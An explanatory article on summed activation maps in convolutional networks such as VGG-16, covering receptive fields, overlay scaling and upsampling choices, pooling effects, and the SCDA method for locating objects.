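# Summed Activation Maps: Showing Which Image Regions a Convolutional Layer Responds To

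## Channels, feature maps and pooling

A summed activation map is a small grid of numbers that shows how strongly one layer of a convolutional neural network responded to each part of an image. Convolutional networks are programs that recognise what is in an image by passing small filters over it in many successive layers. Each layer's output keeps the rough layout of the image, so a person can enlarge it and lay it over the original. Computer vision researchers have used summed maps to pick out the main object in an image and to decide which parts of an image should count most in image search.

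Kalantidis, Mellina and Osindero (2015), in *Cross-dimensional Weighting for Aggregated Deep Convolutional Features*, ran pictures such as tourist photographs of Notre-Dame in Paris through VGG-16, summed the responses of a late layer at each position, and printed a rescaled version of the resulting map next to each photograph. They report that the high values fell on salient visual content, and that similar parts of a building had high values despite large differences in lighting and perspective. If such a map sets the opacity of the photograph, regions of weak response fade out and regions of strong response stay visible. The result, an alpha overlay, can help show where in the picture the layer responded strongly. Most people who look at one would also like to know why the network gave the answer it gave, which is a different and harder question.

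### From pixels to feature maps

VGG-16 is a convenient network to learn on because its structure is regular. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built it from thirteen convolutional layers, all with the same filter size, and three classifying layers. The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers (red, green, blue) for each pixel.

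A convolutional filter is a small square of weights, 3 by 3 in VGG-16. The network multiplies the nine weights by the nine values underneath them, adds up the products, then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats. Suppose a filter for a grey image has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 10 = 570 over a patch with brightness 10 on the left and 200 on the right, and −570 if the two sides are swapped. It is 0 over a patch of even brightness. The network then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero. So this filter gives a large number at vertical edges that go from dark to bright, left to right, and zero at edges that go from bright to dark.

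An activation is the number that ReLU outputs. The activations from one filter make up a channel, and the two-dimensional grid they form is that channel's feature map. VGG-16's first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 feature maps of each image.

Training adjusts the weights, and a constant that each filter adds to its sum, using 1.3 million labelled photographs. Some filters end up close to the toy example. Deep Learning with Python's *Interpreting what ConvNets learn* plots one first-layer channel of a small network for a photograph of a cat, and the channel appears to detect diagonal edges. According to the same chapter, another copy of the network may have different channels, because training does not always produce the same filters.

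From the second layer on, each filter covers all the channels of the layer before it. A 3 by 3 filter over 64 channels has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, so its output combines edges, colours and whatever else the first layer's channels respond to. After a dozen such layers, channels respond to fairly complicated things. In *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) grouped image patches by how similar their activations were in VGG-16. In the eighth convolutional layer, patches grouped together shared a texture or a simple shape, such as animal fur, water or slanting lines. In the thirteenth, they shared a kind of object (cars, insects, dog faces), and the channels most active on the car patches responded to windows, wheels and bonnets.

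At the edge of the picture, part of the filter would hang over the border. The cat network skips those positions, so a 180 by 180 image gives a 178 by 178 feature map. VGG-16 instead surrounds each layer's input with a one-pixel frame of zeros, known as padding, so the feature map is the same size as the input.

### Pooling, and the layers that classify

Max pooling shrinks the grid in VGG-16. A pooling layer divides each feature map into windows of 2 by 2 activations and keeps the largest activation in each. A window holding 0, 3, 1 and 0 becomes a single 3. Pooling halves the number of cells along each side of the grid and discards the 3's position within its window. It has no weights to train, and it treats each channel separately, so the number of channels stays the same.

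Pooling also reduces the share of zeros, since a window's output is zero only if all four of its values were zero. Yu and colleagues counted zeros across a large set of test images and found that the share of activations that are exactly zero generally rises in later layers but dips at the pooling layers.

VGG-16 has five pooling layers, which follow its second, fourth, seventh, tenth and thirteenth convolutional layers. The last pooling layer outputs 512 feature maps of 7 by 7, or 25,088 numbers. These go into three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer before. The first two have 4,096 units each. The third has 1,000, one for each category in the ImageNet competition for which Simonyan and Zisserman trained the network. Its outputs are raw scores called logits, which a final softmax step converts into probabilities that add up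 to one.

The first of those three layers has 25,088 × 4,096 weights, about 103 million, and the three together have about 124 million of the network's 138 million. Roughly nine tenths of VGG-16's weights therefore come after the last point where a summed activation map is possible.

### The activation tensor and its sum

The feature maps of one layer stack into the activation tensor $A$, a block of numbers with height $H$, width $W$ and depth $C$, the number of channels. $A_k(i,j)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The tensor can be sliced by channel or by position. *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2016) describes the output of VGG-16's last pooling layer both as 512 feature maps of 7 by 7 and as 49 cells with 512 activations each.

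The summed activation map takes the cells one at a time and adds up what is in them:

$$S(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{C} A_k(i,j)$$

Dividing by $C$ would give the average, which is the same map on a different scale. Because ReLU has already set negative values to zero, activations can't cancel each other in the sum, and $S(i,j)$ is zero only where every channel is zero. A cell with activations 0, 4, 0 and 5 gets a 9, as does a cell with 3, 2, 2 and 2. A high value can therefore come from one very active channel or from many moderately active ones. In the Paris photographs, Kalantidis and colleagues found that their map tended to favour places where many channels were active at once.

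Wei and colleagues, who call $S$ the "aggregation map", argue that a single channel is a poor guide to where the object is, since it may respond to the bird in one picture and to a patch of background in the next. The reason for adding channels that respond to different things is that a region where many of them respond is more likely to be an object. This is an assumption about photographs and about how training distributes the filters, and the formula does not guarantee it. The formula also does not refer to any class, so a photograph has the same map whether one is asking about "church" or "bus". Other methods weight each channel by class before adding.

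### How much of the picture lies behind one cell

A cell in a late layer depends on a much larger part of the picture than the spot matching its position on the grid. The region of input pixels that can influence the cell is its receptive field, whose size depends only on the filter sizes and step lengths.

Let $r$ be the side of a cell's receptive field in pixels, and $d$ the distance in pixels between the fields of two neighbouring cells. For the image itself both are 1. Now add a layer whose window is $k$ cells wide. The first of those $k$ cells brings in $r$ pixels, and each of the other $k-1$ extends the region by another $d$. If the window moves $s$ cells at a time, the new fields also lie $s$ times as far apart:

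$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (k-1)\,d, \qquad d_{\text{new}} = s\,d$$

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example with a 3 by 3 input. A 2 by 2 filter produces outputs that each depend on four input values. A second 2 by 2 filter, applied to those outputs, produces one output that depends on all nine. This matches the rule, by which the width of the input region is 1 + 1 = 2 after the first filter and 2 + 1 = 3 after the second.

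In VGG-16, the first two convolutional layers increase $r$ from 1 to 3 to 5. The first pooling layer has $k = 2$, which increases $r$ to 6. It moves two cells at a time, so $d$ becomes 2. The number of pixels each 3 by 3 filter adds doubles after each pooling layer, from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on, so most of the growth comes in the later layers. The final group starts from $r = 100$ and $d = 16$, and its three convolutions and one pooling layer add 3 × 32 + 16, bringing $r$ to 212. In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) work backwards from the output instead, and their closed formula, $r = 1 + \sum_l (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i$, also gives 212.

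| Pooling layer | Grid of cells | Channels | Receptive field (pixels a side) | Distance between neighbouring fields (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 56 × 56 | 128 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 28 × 28 | 256 | 44 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100 | 16 |
| 5 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 212 | 32 |

The last row matters most for reading overlays. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each of the 7 by 7 cells covers a 32 by 32 pixel square, but pixels from a 212 by 212 square can influence its value. The highlighted square is therefore about 2% of the area that can influence the cell. The larger squares for two side-by-side cells share 180 of their 212 pixel columns.

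Most of the receptive fields also extend past the edge of the image. Counting cells and pixels from zero, the effective padding that Araujo and colleagues list for VGG-16 means that the field of cell $u$ covers pixels $32u - 90$ to $32u + 121$ along each axis. Only the central cell's field, which covers pixels 6 to 217, lies entirely inside the image. A corner cell's field contains 122 by 122 image pixels, a third of its area, and the rest is padding.

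The 2% figure makes things look somewhat worse than they are in practice, because the pixels in a field do not all count equally. A pixel near the centre can affect the cell by many more routes through the layers than a pixel at the edge. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that influence falls off from the centre in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve and that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. Newer networks, however, have larger theoretical fields, measuring 483 pixels a side for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception v3. On an image 224 pixels a side, a cell near the middle can therefore in principle depend on any pixel.

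### Three claims about an overlay

A viewer may draw any of three conclusions from a bright region in an overlay, and each needs different evidence.

The response claim is that the layer responded at a particular cell of the grid. It needs no further experiment because it describes the numbers in $A$.

The cause claim is that the pixels under the bright region caused the response. Only pixels in a cell's receptive field could have done so, and in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 that field covers from about 30% of the picture, for a corner cell, to about 90%, for the central one. Finding out which of those pixels did requires changing pixels and measuring the activation, or computing its gradient, which is how much the activation would change for a tiny change in each pixel. In their university lecture *Interpretability*, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) teach this gradient and the display of activations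 as separate techniques.

The decision claim is that the response affected what the classifier decided, so evidence for it has to come from the network's output. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes one standard measure, the gradient of the class score with respect to every input pixel. A cruder method is to cover part of the image and run the classifier again. In an example from Farhadi and Pratt, the probability of "elephant" drops from 0.95 to 0.75 when a mask hides part of the picture. Both methods relate pixels to the decision without isolating the effect of the layer between them. Testing the response itself would require changing the activation while keeping the image the same. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does something close to this for single features, pairing each activation overlay with images rebuilt after lowering and raising the activation, though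 its output is a picture rather than a class score.

Either claim can be true without the other. A cell may respond strongly because of something 80 pixels away, and a strong response may not affect the prediction if its weights in the classifying layers are near zero. The claims are still very easy to confuse. *WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers* (2026) presents a teaching system that streams a live heatmap from a tiny camera-equipped network. At each position, the heatmap shows the largest activation over a layer's filters, whereas $S$ shows the sum. According to its caption, the heatmap reveals which regions "drive the prediction". Users are advised that if it is bright on the background and not on the object, the training pictures lack variety in their backgrounds.

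The heatmap is evidence only that the layer responds to the background, while the diagnosis requires that the background affect the model's decision. The diagnosis may well be right, and it is a sensible first guess for a student with a webcam. The student could test it in another minute by covering the background and checking whether the class score changes.

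## Making the overlay from VGG-16's pooling layers

To make an overlay, a program runs the image through the network as far as a chosen pooling layer and keeps that layer's output. It adds up the channels, rescales the sums to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the small grid to the size of the image, and uses the result as opacity. Each step takes a line or two of code. The steps after the addition involve choices, so two people with the same network and photograph can get overlays that look quite different.

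### Running the network and recording a layer

Preprocessing for VGG-16 commonly shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, crops it to the central 224 by 224 pixels, and subtracts the average colour of the training images. The map then covers only the cropped picture. Stretching it over an uncropped square photograph moves activations near the edges outwards by up to 16 pixels, which is half the width of a cell in the last pooling layer.

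Cropping is optional because convolutional and pooling layers accept images of any size. Kalantidis and colleagues kept their photographs at the original size and got better image search results than with a fixed size. A 512 by 512 image gives a 16 by 16 grid at the fifth pooling layer instead of the usual 7 by 7. Each cell's receptive field is still 212 pixels wide, so each cell depends on a smaller share of the larger image.

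A programmer can record a layer's output in PyTorch by attaching a hook, a function that the library calls whenever the layer runs. In the VGG-16 in PyTorch's torchvision package, the five pooling layers are modules 4, 9, 16, 23 and 30 of the convolutional part. The chapter in Deep Learning with Python instead builds a second model that takes the same input and returns the output of every convolutional and pooling layer at once.

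Neither route needs the three fully connected layers, so the program can finish the overlay before the network computes any class scores. This is probably the clearest reason an overlay alone can't establish the decision claim.

*pytorch-convis* (ProGamerGov, 2018) contains two short programs that display the activations of convolutional, ReLU or pooling layers. The supported networks include VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. One program writes a separate image for every channel. The other writes a single heatmap "composed of every channel in the specified layer", though the README does not give the formula for combining them. *Deep Learning with Python* recommends plotting every channel separately, on the grounds that channels encode relatively independent features. Summing the channels is appealing because it produces one image instead of the 512 needed to plot each channel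 in VGG-16's last pooling layer.

### The formula

The whole procedure in pseudocode, for a 224 by 224 image and pooling layer p:

```
x   = preprocess(image)
A   = output of layer p when the network runs on x     # H × W × C
S   = sum of A over its C channels                     # H × W
if max(S) = min(S): stop                               # flat map
a   = (S − min(S)) / (max(S) − min(S))                 # now 0 to 1
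a   = upsample(a) to 224 × 224, then clip to 0–1
out = a × image + (1 − a) × background
```

The last line is the standard formula for laying one picture over another:

$$O(x,y) = a(x,y)\,I(x,y) + \bigl(1 - a(x,y)\bigr)\,B(x,y)$$

$I$ is the image, $B$ is the background, and $a$ is the opacity, which graphics programs call alpha. The program applies the formula to red, green and blue separately, with the same $a$ for all three. The viewer sees the original pixel where $a$ is 1, only the background where it is 0, and an even mixture where it is 0.5. The formula uses the ordinary photograph because the preprocessed version has negative values and would come out in the wrong colours.

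The flat-map check is there because a map with the same value everywhere would make the program divide by zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three channels on a 2 by 2 grid:

$$\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\3&1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}6&2\\3&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The lowest sum is 1 and the highest is 6. Min-max scaling subtracts 1 from every cell and divides by 5:

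$$a = \begin{bmatrix}1&0.2\\0.4&0\end{bmatrix}$$

Now lay this over an evenly grey photograph, in which every pixel has a brightness of 200 out of 255, with black as the background. Black has a brightness of 0, so the second term of the formula vanishes and each pixel gets $200a$. An alternative is to divide by the maximum without subtracting anything first. Here is what both give if the program fills each quarter of the photograph with its cell's value:

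| Cell | Sum | Opacity, min-max | Brightness on black | Opacity, divided by maximum | Brightness on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.33 | 67 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 33 |

Min-max scaling turns the bottom right quarter pure black. A viewer would naturally conclude that the layer did not respond there, but the third channel had an activation of 1. Min-max scaling always turns the weakest cell black, however strongly the layer responded in it. Dividing by the maximum gives zero only to cells where every channel was zero, and it preserves the ratios between cells. The bottom left cell has one and a half times the sum of the top right one, and their scaled values, 100 and 67, keep that ratio, whereas min-max scaling makes the bottom left cell look twice as bright.

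Dividing by the maximum limits the overlay's contrast. The darkest quarter still has a sixth of its original brightness, and in a real map where all the sums are fairly high, most of the photograph stays visible.

The background also affects how the overlay reads. On white, which has a brightness of 255, the min-max opacities give 200, 244, 233 and 255, so the strongest response is now the darkest part of the picture. On black, a dark object can look the same as a weak response. A pixel of brightness 40 at full opacity and one of brightness 200 at an opacity of 0.2 both come out at 40, so a black bird would be practically invisible even if the layer responded to it very strongly. It is worth looking at the map without the photograph before concluding anything from a dark area.

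### What rescaling removes

Both kinds of scaling use the highest value in the individual image, so the overlay does not show the absolute strength of the response. Multiplying every sum in the example by ten would not change the overlay. A photograph that barely activates the layer can therefore look as vivid as one that activates it strongly.

Min-max scaling also discards any constant added to every cell. For example, if a map's sums are 105, 101, 102 and 100, the layer responded almost equally everywhere, but min-max scaling gives 1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, the same opacities as in the worked example. Dividing by the maximum gives 1, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.95, which describes the map much better because almost nothing in the photograph is faded out.

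People scale each image separately because one fixed scale would leave many overlays nearly black. According to *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), which compares methods for finding objects with networks trained only on image labels, the highest and lowest scores "differ vastly across images". Someone who wants to compare images could divide every map by the same number, such as a high value from a large set of photographs, and accept that some overlays will be dark because the layer responded weakly to those images. Printing the maximum next to each overlay is simpler and loses no information.

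Captum, Meta's explanation library for PyTorch, normally divides a map by a number close to the map's maximum, and it warns that the displayed result may be misleading when that number is below 0.00001. The warning appears for maps that are practically zero, but it would not appear for a response that is only a hundred times weaker than usual.

A single cell can also change how the rest of a min-max map looks. If each object cell has a sum of 100 and each background cell has a sum of 40, the background gets an opacity of 0. If one corner cell then drops to 0, the minimum falls from 40 to 0 and the rest of the background gets an opacity of 0.4, although its sums haven't changed. Dividing by the maximum gives those cells an opacity of 0.4 in both cases.

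Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, documented a more severe form of this in class activation maps, which can contain negative values. In some images one patch had a very low value, and subtracting it raised all the other values so much that almost the whole picture counted as the object. They measured how often a box drawn around the highlighted region matched the object's true position, averaging the results over three thresholds for a match. For VGG-16, switching from min-max scaling to division by the maximum raised the score from 60.02 to 60.85 on ImageNet and from 63.71 to 64.54 on a set of bird photographs. For Inception v3, the gain on the bird photographs was larger, from 56.68 to 59.10.

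These gains are small on average, which fits their explanation that most images have no such patch. One of the six localisation methods they tested did slightly better with min-max scaling on most of the networks and image sets. They also propose subtracting a low percentile instead of the minimum, so that a few very low values can't set the scale, and this improved both VGG-16 scores further. The effect should be milder for a summed map after ReLU, because its values can't go below zero, which limits how far a low cell can pull the minimum down.

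Readers often can't tell which scaling produced a published overlay. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* lists five localisation methods. In their released code, two divide by the maximum and three use min-max scaling, but the paper for one of those three follows the original CAM method, which divides by the maximum.

### Clipping and gamma

Two further adjustments change how large the bright region looks. The first, clipping, lowers every sum above a chosen ceiling to that ceiling before scaling. With a ceiling of 3, the sums 6, 2, 3 and 1 become 3, 2, 3 and 1. Dividing these by their maximum and multiplying by grey pixels of 200 gives 200, 133, 200 and 67. Half of the picture is now at full brightness instead of a quarter, and the viewer can't see that one bright cell had twice the sum of the other.

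Clipping keeps a single extreme value from making the rest of the map look dark. By default, Captum clips the highest values that together make up 2% of the map's total. It takes a map the size of the image, so clipping comes after enlargement. The clipped pixels have above-average values, so barring ties they make up at most 2% of the image, or about 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture. That is roughly the area of one cell of the last pooling layer. The default therefore flattens the top of the highest peak and leaves the rest of the map in proportion.

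Gamma correction raises each opacity to a power, $a^\gamma$, which changes the values between 0 and 1 but leaves 0 and 1 as they are. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the square root, the min-max opacities in the worked example become 1, 0.45, 0.63 and 0, and the brightness of the bottom left quarter rises from 80 to 126. With $\gamma = 2$, it falls to 32. If a viewer considers a region highlighted when it is at least half opaque, the original opacity needed drops from 0.5 to 0.25 with the square root and rises to 0.71 with squaring. Depending on $\gamma$, the same map can therefore appear to cover most of a dog or only its nose.

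To make their maps of Notre-Dame, Kalantidis and colleagues divide the sums by their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) and then take the square root of each result. They report that the choice of norm made very little difference to image search. It makes no difference to an overlay that later scales the map by its maximum, since a norm only divides every cell by the same number. The square root does change the overlay, making moderately active parts of the building look stronger relative to the peak than the plain sum would. Kalantidis and colleagues used the square root to weight positions for a search engine. Powers are also used in training one network to imitate another.

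### Enlarging the grid

The last pooling layer gives 49 sums for a picture with 50,176 pixels, so upsampling has to turn each sum into 1,024 opacities. The most literal method, nearest-neighbour upsampling, gives every pixel in a 32 by 32 square the value of its cell, and the result looks like a chessboard in shades of grey. Most published overlays look smooth because they interpolate between cells.

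Bilinear interpolation places each cell's value at the centre of its square and takes a weighted average of the nearest four centres for any point between them. Enlarging the opacities of the worked example from 2 by 2 to 4 by 4 gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0.8&0.4&0.2\\0.85&0.675&0.325&0.15\\0.55&0.425&0.175&0.05\\0.4&0.3&0.1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The four corners are the original values. The other twelve numbers, such as the 0.675 near the middle, are averages that the network never computed. We can't tell from the grid whether the response faded gradually from the top left towards the bottom right, as the picture suggests, or stopped abruptly at the outline of an object.

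For VGG-16's last pooling layer, interpolation turns one active cell surrounded by zeros into a soft blob 64 pixels wide, more than a quarter of the picture's width. The blob peaks at the centre of the cell's 32 by 32 pixel square, but that exact position comes only from the interpolation rule.

Wei and colleagues turned their maps into masks, then enlarged them with bicubic interpolation, which computes each value from sixteen neighbours and gives smoother curves. Bicubic interpolation can also overshoot next to a steep change, producing values slightly below 0 or above 1, so the pseudocode clips the opacities after upsampling.

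Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2021) argue in *F-CAM* that interpolation ignores the object's colour, texture and shape, and that this causes the blob-like regions with inaccurate boundaries typical of class activation maps. In their simulation, the coarseness of the grid limited how accurately a map could locate an object. They instead use a small additional network that learns to enlarge the map. They train it to favour giving neighbouring pixels of similar colour the same label, and to favour large regions for both the object and the background. The resulting maps located objects considerably better in tests on birds and everyday objects.

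That is a good solution for finding the bird, but it is less suitable for finding where the layer responded. The sharp outline in such a map comes largely from the photograph's colours and from assumptions about the size of objects, so it is not evidence of a sharp boundary in the layer's activations.

*FeatUp* (2024) enlarges the activations before computing a map. In its test on a vision transformer, a network that works on square patches of the image, a learned upsampler enlarged a 14 by 14 grid of activations to 224 by 224. The paper reports stronger and more precise explanations, measured by how much the highlighted regions affect the classifier's output. This measure at least involves the classifier's decision, unlike a comparison with an object's outline. The added detail is still the upsampler's estimate, because the original network never computed activations at that resolution.

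*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) raises a different objection. Bilinear interpolation spreads a cell's value over the distance to the neighbouring cells, which is unrelated to the region of the image that determined the value. The paper proposes spreading each value in a bell-shaped curve as wide as the cell's effective receptive field. It states that the aim is not higher resolution. For a layer whose cells depend on wide areas, the overlay should be blurrier than the usual one, but the blur would show roughly which pixels could have affected each cell.

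The chessboard is the safest picture of which regions the layer responds to, because every visible edge in it is the edge of a real cell. Showing it beside the smooth version takes one more line of code.

### Overlay or coloured heatmap

Many tools instead show the map as a coloured layer on top of the photograph. They convert each value to a colour, often from blue for low to red for high, and mix that colour with the image at a constant opacity. Captum offers both kinds of overlay. Its "alpha_scaling" mode uses the map as each pixel's opacity, and its "blended_heat_map" mode puts the colours over a grey version of the photograph at an opacity of 0.5. A third mode multiplies the image by the map, which is the same as an alpha overlay on black. The "alpha_scaling" picture normally appears on a white page, so it can look like the opposite of the third mode's picture even though the map is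 identical.

An alpha overlay shows the photograph in its original colours where the response was strong and hides the rest, which makes it hard to see what the layer failed to respond to. TruLens' *Visualization Methods*, the documentation of another explanation toolkit, describes a compromise in which the masked parts of the image keep an opacity of 0.2 by default, so their outlines remain faintly visible. The same defaults blur the map before displaying it, so some of the smoothness in the result comes from the blur.

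A coloured heatmap leaves the whole photograph visible and, with a colour bar beside it, lets the viewer read approximate values even over dark objects. But it tints everything, including regions with no response, which turn blue. A red patch over a red car is also hard to judge. Captum avoids that problem by using a grey photograph.

The mixing also differs. fchollet (2020), in *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, a much-copied example on the Keras library's website, multiplies the heat colours by 0.4 and adds them to the full photograph. The same line appears in *Deep Learning with Python*, with a comment that describes the heatmap as having 40% opacity. Under the alpha formula, 40% for the heatmap would leave 60% for the photograph. For a pixel with a red value of 200 under a heat colour with a red value of 255, the alpha formula gives 0.4 × 255 + 0.6 × 200 = 222. The Keras code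 gives 302, which is more than a screen can display, so the library rescales the entire picture before saving it. A pixel's final brightness therefore depends on the brightest pixel in the picture.

The same code converts the small grid to colours and then enlarges the coloured picture. The enlarged picture therefore contains purple between a dark red cell and a dark blue one, although purple is not on the colour scale. Enlarging the numbers before colouring them would give green and yellow in between, which are the scale's colours for medium values. An alpha overlay avoids this problem because it involves no colour conversion.

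### Summing before or after max pooling

A summed map from a pooling layer is not simply a smaller version of the summed map from the convolutional layer before it. Max pooling looks for the largest activation in each channel separately, and two channels may have their largest activations at different places in the same window. Take a 2 by 2 window with two channels:

$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{bmatrix}$$

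Adding the channels before pooling gives 4 in the top left corner, 4 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Pooling first reduces each channel to a single 4, and the sum is 8. If both channels had peaked in the same corner, the sum would be 8 in either order, so the two cases look the same after pooling.

In general, for the four positions $p$ in a window,

$$\max_p \sum_k A_k(p) \;\le\; \sum_k \max_p A_k(p) \;\le\; 4 \max_p \sum_k A_k(p)$$

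The left side is the highest sum at any one position, and the middle is the value in the map after pooling. The upper limit of four follows because each channel's maximum lies at one of four positions, and the maxima at any one position can't add up to more than the highest sum. So a cell in a pooled map may overstate the strongest response at a single position by a factor of up to four, and the factor varies across the picture.

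Summing the channels after pooling can change which of two regions looks brighter. Suppose four channels each peak at 3 in one pooling window, each in a different corner and with zeros elsewhere. No position sums to more than 3 before pooling, but the pooled cell sums to 12. In another window, two channels both peak at 5 in the same position, so the highest sum is 10 both before and after pooling. The first window is brighter in the pooled map, even though the second one's peak was more than three times as high before pooling. This may favor regions with many small, scattered features, though how often it matters in real photographs would have to be tested.

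Kalantidis and colleagues describe their map as favouring places where features occur together. They took the map from VGG-16's last pooling layer, which pools over 2 by 2 windows of positions spaced 16 pixels apart in the image. Features therefore count as occurring together if they fall in the same window, even if they are at different positions within it.

The same researchers found that the last pooling layer consistently did better in image search than the convolutional layer before it. In that test they added activations over all positions to get one number per channel, which is a different sum from $S$. The result supports using the pooled activations for search, but it does not show which layer more accurately indicates where the responses were.

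The map from before pooling is clearly better for showing position accurately. Just before the last pooling layer, the grid is 14 by 14, which gives 196 cells, compared with 49 after pooling. The program should record the values before pooling but after ReLU, so that the sum contains no negative values.

Average pooling avoids the problem because averaging and adding give the same result in either order. The programs in *pytorch-convis* can replace max pooling with average pooling. Doing so in a network trained with max pooling changes the input to every later layer, however, so the resulting map describes a somewhat different network.

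### From the first pooling layer to the fifth

The five pooling layers of VGG-16 give five overlays of the same photograph, and these tend to look very different. A cell in the first layer has a 6-pixel receptive field, so it can respond to an edge, a spot or a patch of colour but not to anything as large as an eye. In the fifth layer, a large part of the picture can influence each cell.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, plotted maps of this kind at several depths for networks that classify images or recognise faces. They summed the absolute values of the activations, which after ReLU is the same as the plain sum. The high values fell on points where brightness changes sharply in the first layers, on distinctive parts such as eyes or wheels in the middle layers, and on whole objects in the last layers. For the face network, the middle maps were strongest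 around the eyes, nose and lips, and the late map covered the full face.

Their networks were mostly newer designs, such as ResNet and Inception, and for the ImageNet comparison they took the maps just before the network shrinks the grid. VGG-16's pooling layers probably follow the same order, since its channels also go from edges through textures to kinds of object. The "eyes or wheels" stage is harder to match to one of the five layers, but the third or fourth is a reasonable guess. The answer may well depend on how large the object is in the picture.

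The coarse grid causes part of the change from outlines to whole objects. Zagoruyko and Komodakis note that their last maps are blurry because the original resolution is 7 by 7. A face 60 pixels wide spans only about two cells, so even if the layer responded only to the eyes, the enlarged map would light up most of the face. One can test this by averaging the map from an early pooling layer down to 7 by 7 and enlarging it again in the same way. Any remaining difference between that picture and the fifth overlay can't be due to the coarse grid alone.

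Brightness is not comparable across the five overlays because each has its own scale, and the first sums 64 channels while the fifth sums 512. If the dog's ear is bright at the first pooling layer and dim at the fifth, other parts of the picture had relatively higher sums at the fifth, but the ear's own sum may still have gone up.

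## Locating birds, dogs, aircraft and cars without labels

Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation (SCDA) uses a summed activation map to find the main object in a photograph. Wei and colleagues designed it in 2016 for a search engine that takes a picture of a mallard and returns other mallards rather than other kinds of duck. The background interferes with such a search, so they wanted to discard it without anyone naming the bird or drawing a box around it. They also measured how often SCDA found the object, so their work is one of the better tests of what a summed map can do.

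### From the summed map to a box

SCDA relies on the idea that a place where many channels respond is probably part of an object. Single channels in VGG-16's last pooling layer are less reliable. One responded to a pine warbler's tail in one photograph and to a vireo's head in another. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the network spreading each concept over many channels and using each channel for many concepts.

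SCDA adds up the 512 channels and calculates the mean of the resulting map, $\bar{S}$. It then marks every cell that exceeds the mean:

$$M(i,j) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S(i,j) > \bar{S}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The marked cells may form several separate regions. SCDA keeps the largest, on the assumption that stray patches of plant or cloud are smaller than the main object, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains it. Here is a made-up map on a 5 by 5 grid:

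$$S = \begin{bmatrix}1&2&1&0&6\\1&8&9&1&1\\2&9&9&3&0\\1&7&8&2&1\\0&1&1&1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The sums add up to 75, so the mean is 3. Seven cells exceed it. Six of them form a block two cells wide and three high, and the seventh, with a sum of 6, is in the top right corner. SCDA drops the corner cell and draws a 6-cell box around the block. A box around all seven cells would cover 16.

### Results on four sets of photographs

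Wei and colleagues tested SCDA on photographs from four collections: birds (CUB200-2011), dogs (Stanford Dogs), aircraft and cars. They used a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet's labels, gave it no further training, and used the collections' own boxes only for scoring. The score, called intersection over union, is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box counts as correct if its score is above 50%. If the object in the example fills the block exactly, the 16-cell box scores 6/16, or 37.5%, and fails because of a single stray cell.

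| Photographs | SCDA, correct boxes (%) | Without the largest-region step (%) | Older method without deep learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.79 | 45.18 | 69.37 |
| Dogs | 78.86 | 68.67 | 36.23 |
| Aircraft | 94.91 | 59.83 | 42.11 |
| Cars | 90.96 | 79.36 | 93.05 |

Keeping only the largest region adds more than 30 points for birds and aircraft but only 10 to 12 for dogs and cars. Wei and colleagues relate this to object size, since most true boxes for birds and aircraft cover less than half of the picture. A stray cell far from the object enlarges a small box by a greater proportion than a large one.

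The mean threshold probably adds to the problem. For example, in a grid of 100 cells, each object cell might have a sum of 10, while half of the background cells have a sum of 1 and the other half a sum of 3. If the object fills 40 cells, the mean is 5.2 and no background cell exceeds it. If the object fills only 4 cells, the mean falls to 2.32 and 48 background cells exceed it. If enough of those 48 cells touch each other, they form a larger region than the object, and SCDA draws its box around them instead.

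The older method takes candidate boxes from an existing program, matches them across photographs, and picks the ones that stand out. It beat SCDA on cars by about two points. Wei and colleagues note that it often returned the entire picture for aircraft, which is nearly always wrong because aircraft rarely fill the frame. A whole-picture box passes the 50% test whenever the true box covers more than half of the picture, so some of the older method's success on cars may come from such boxes. Cars also look fairly similar from one photograph to the next, which should help a method that matches regions.

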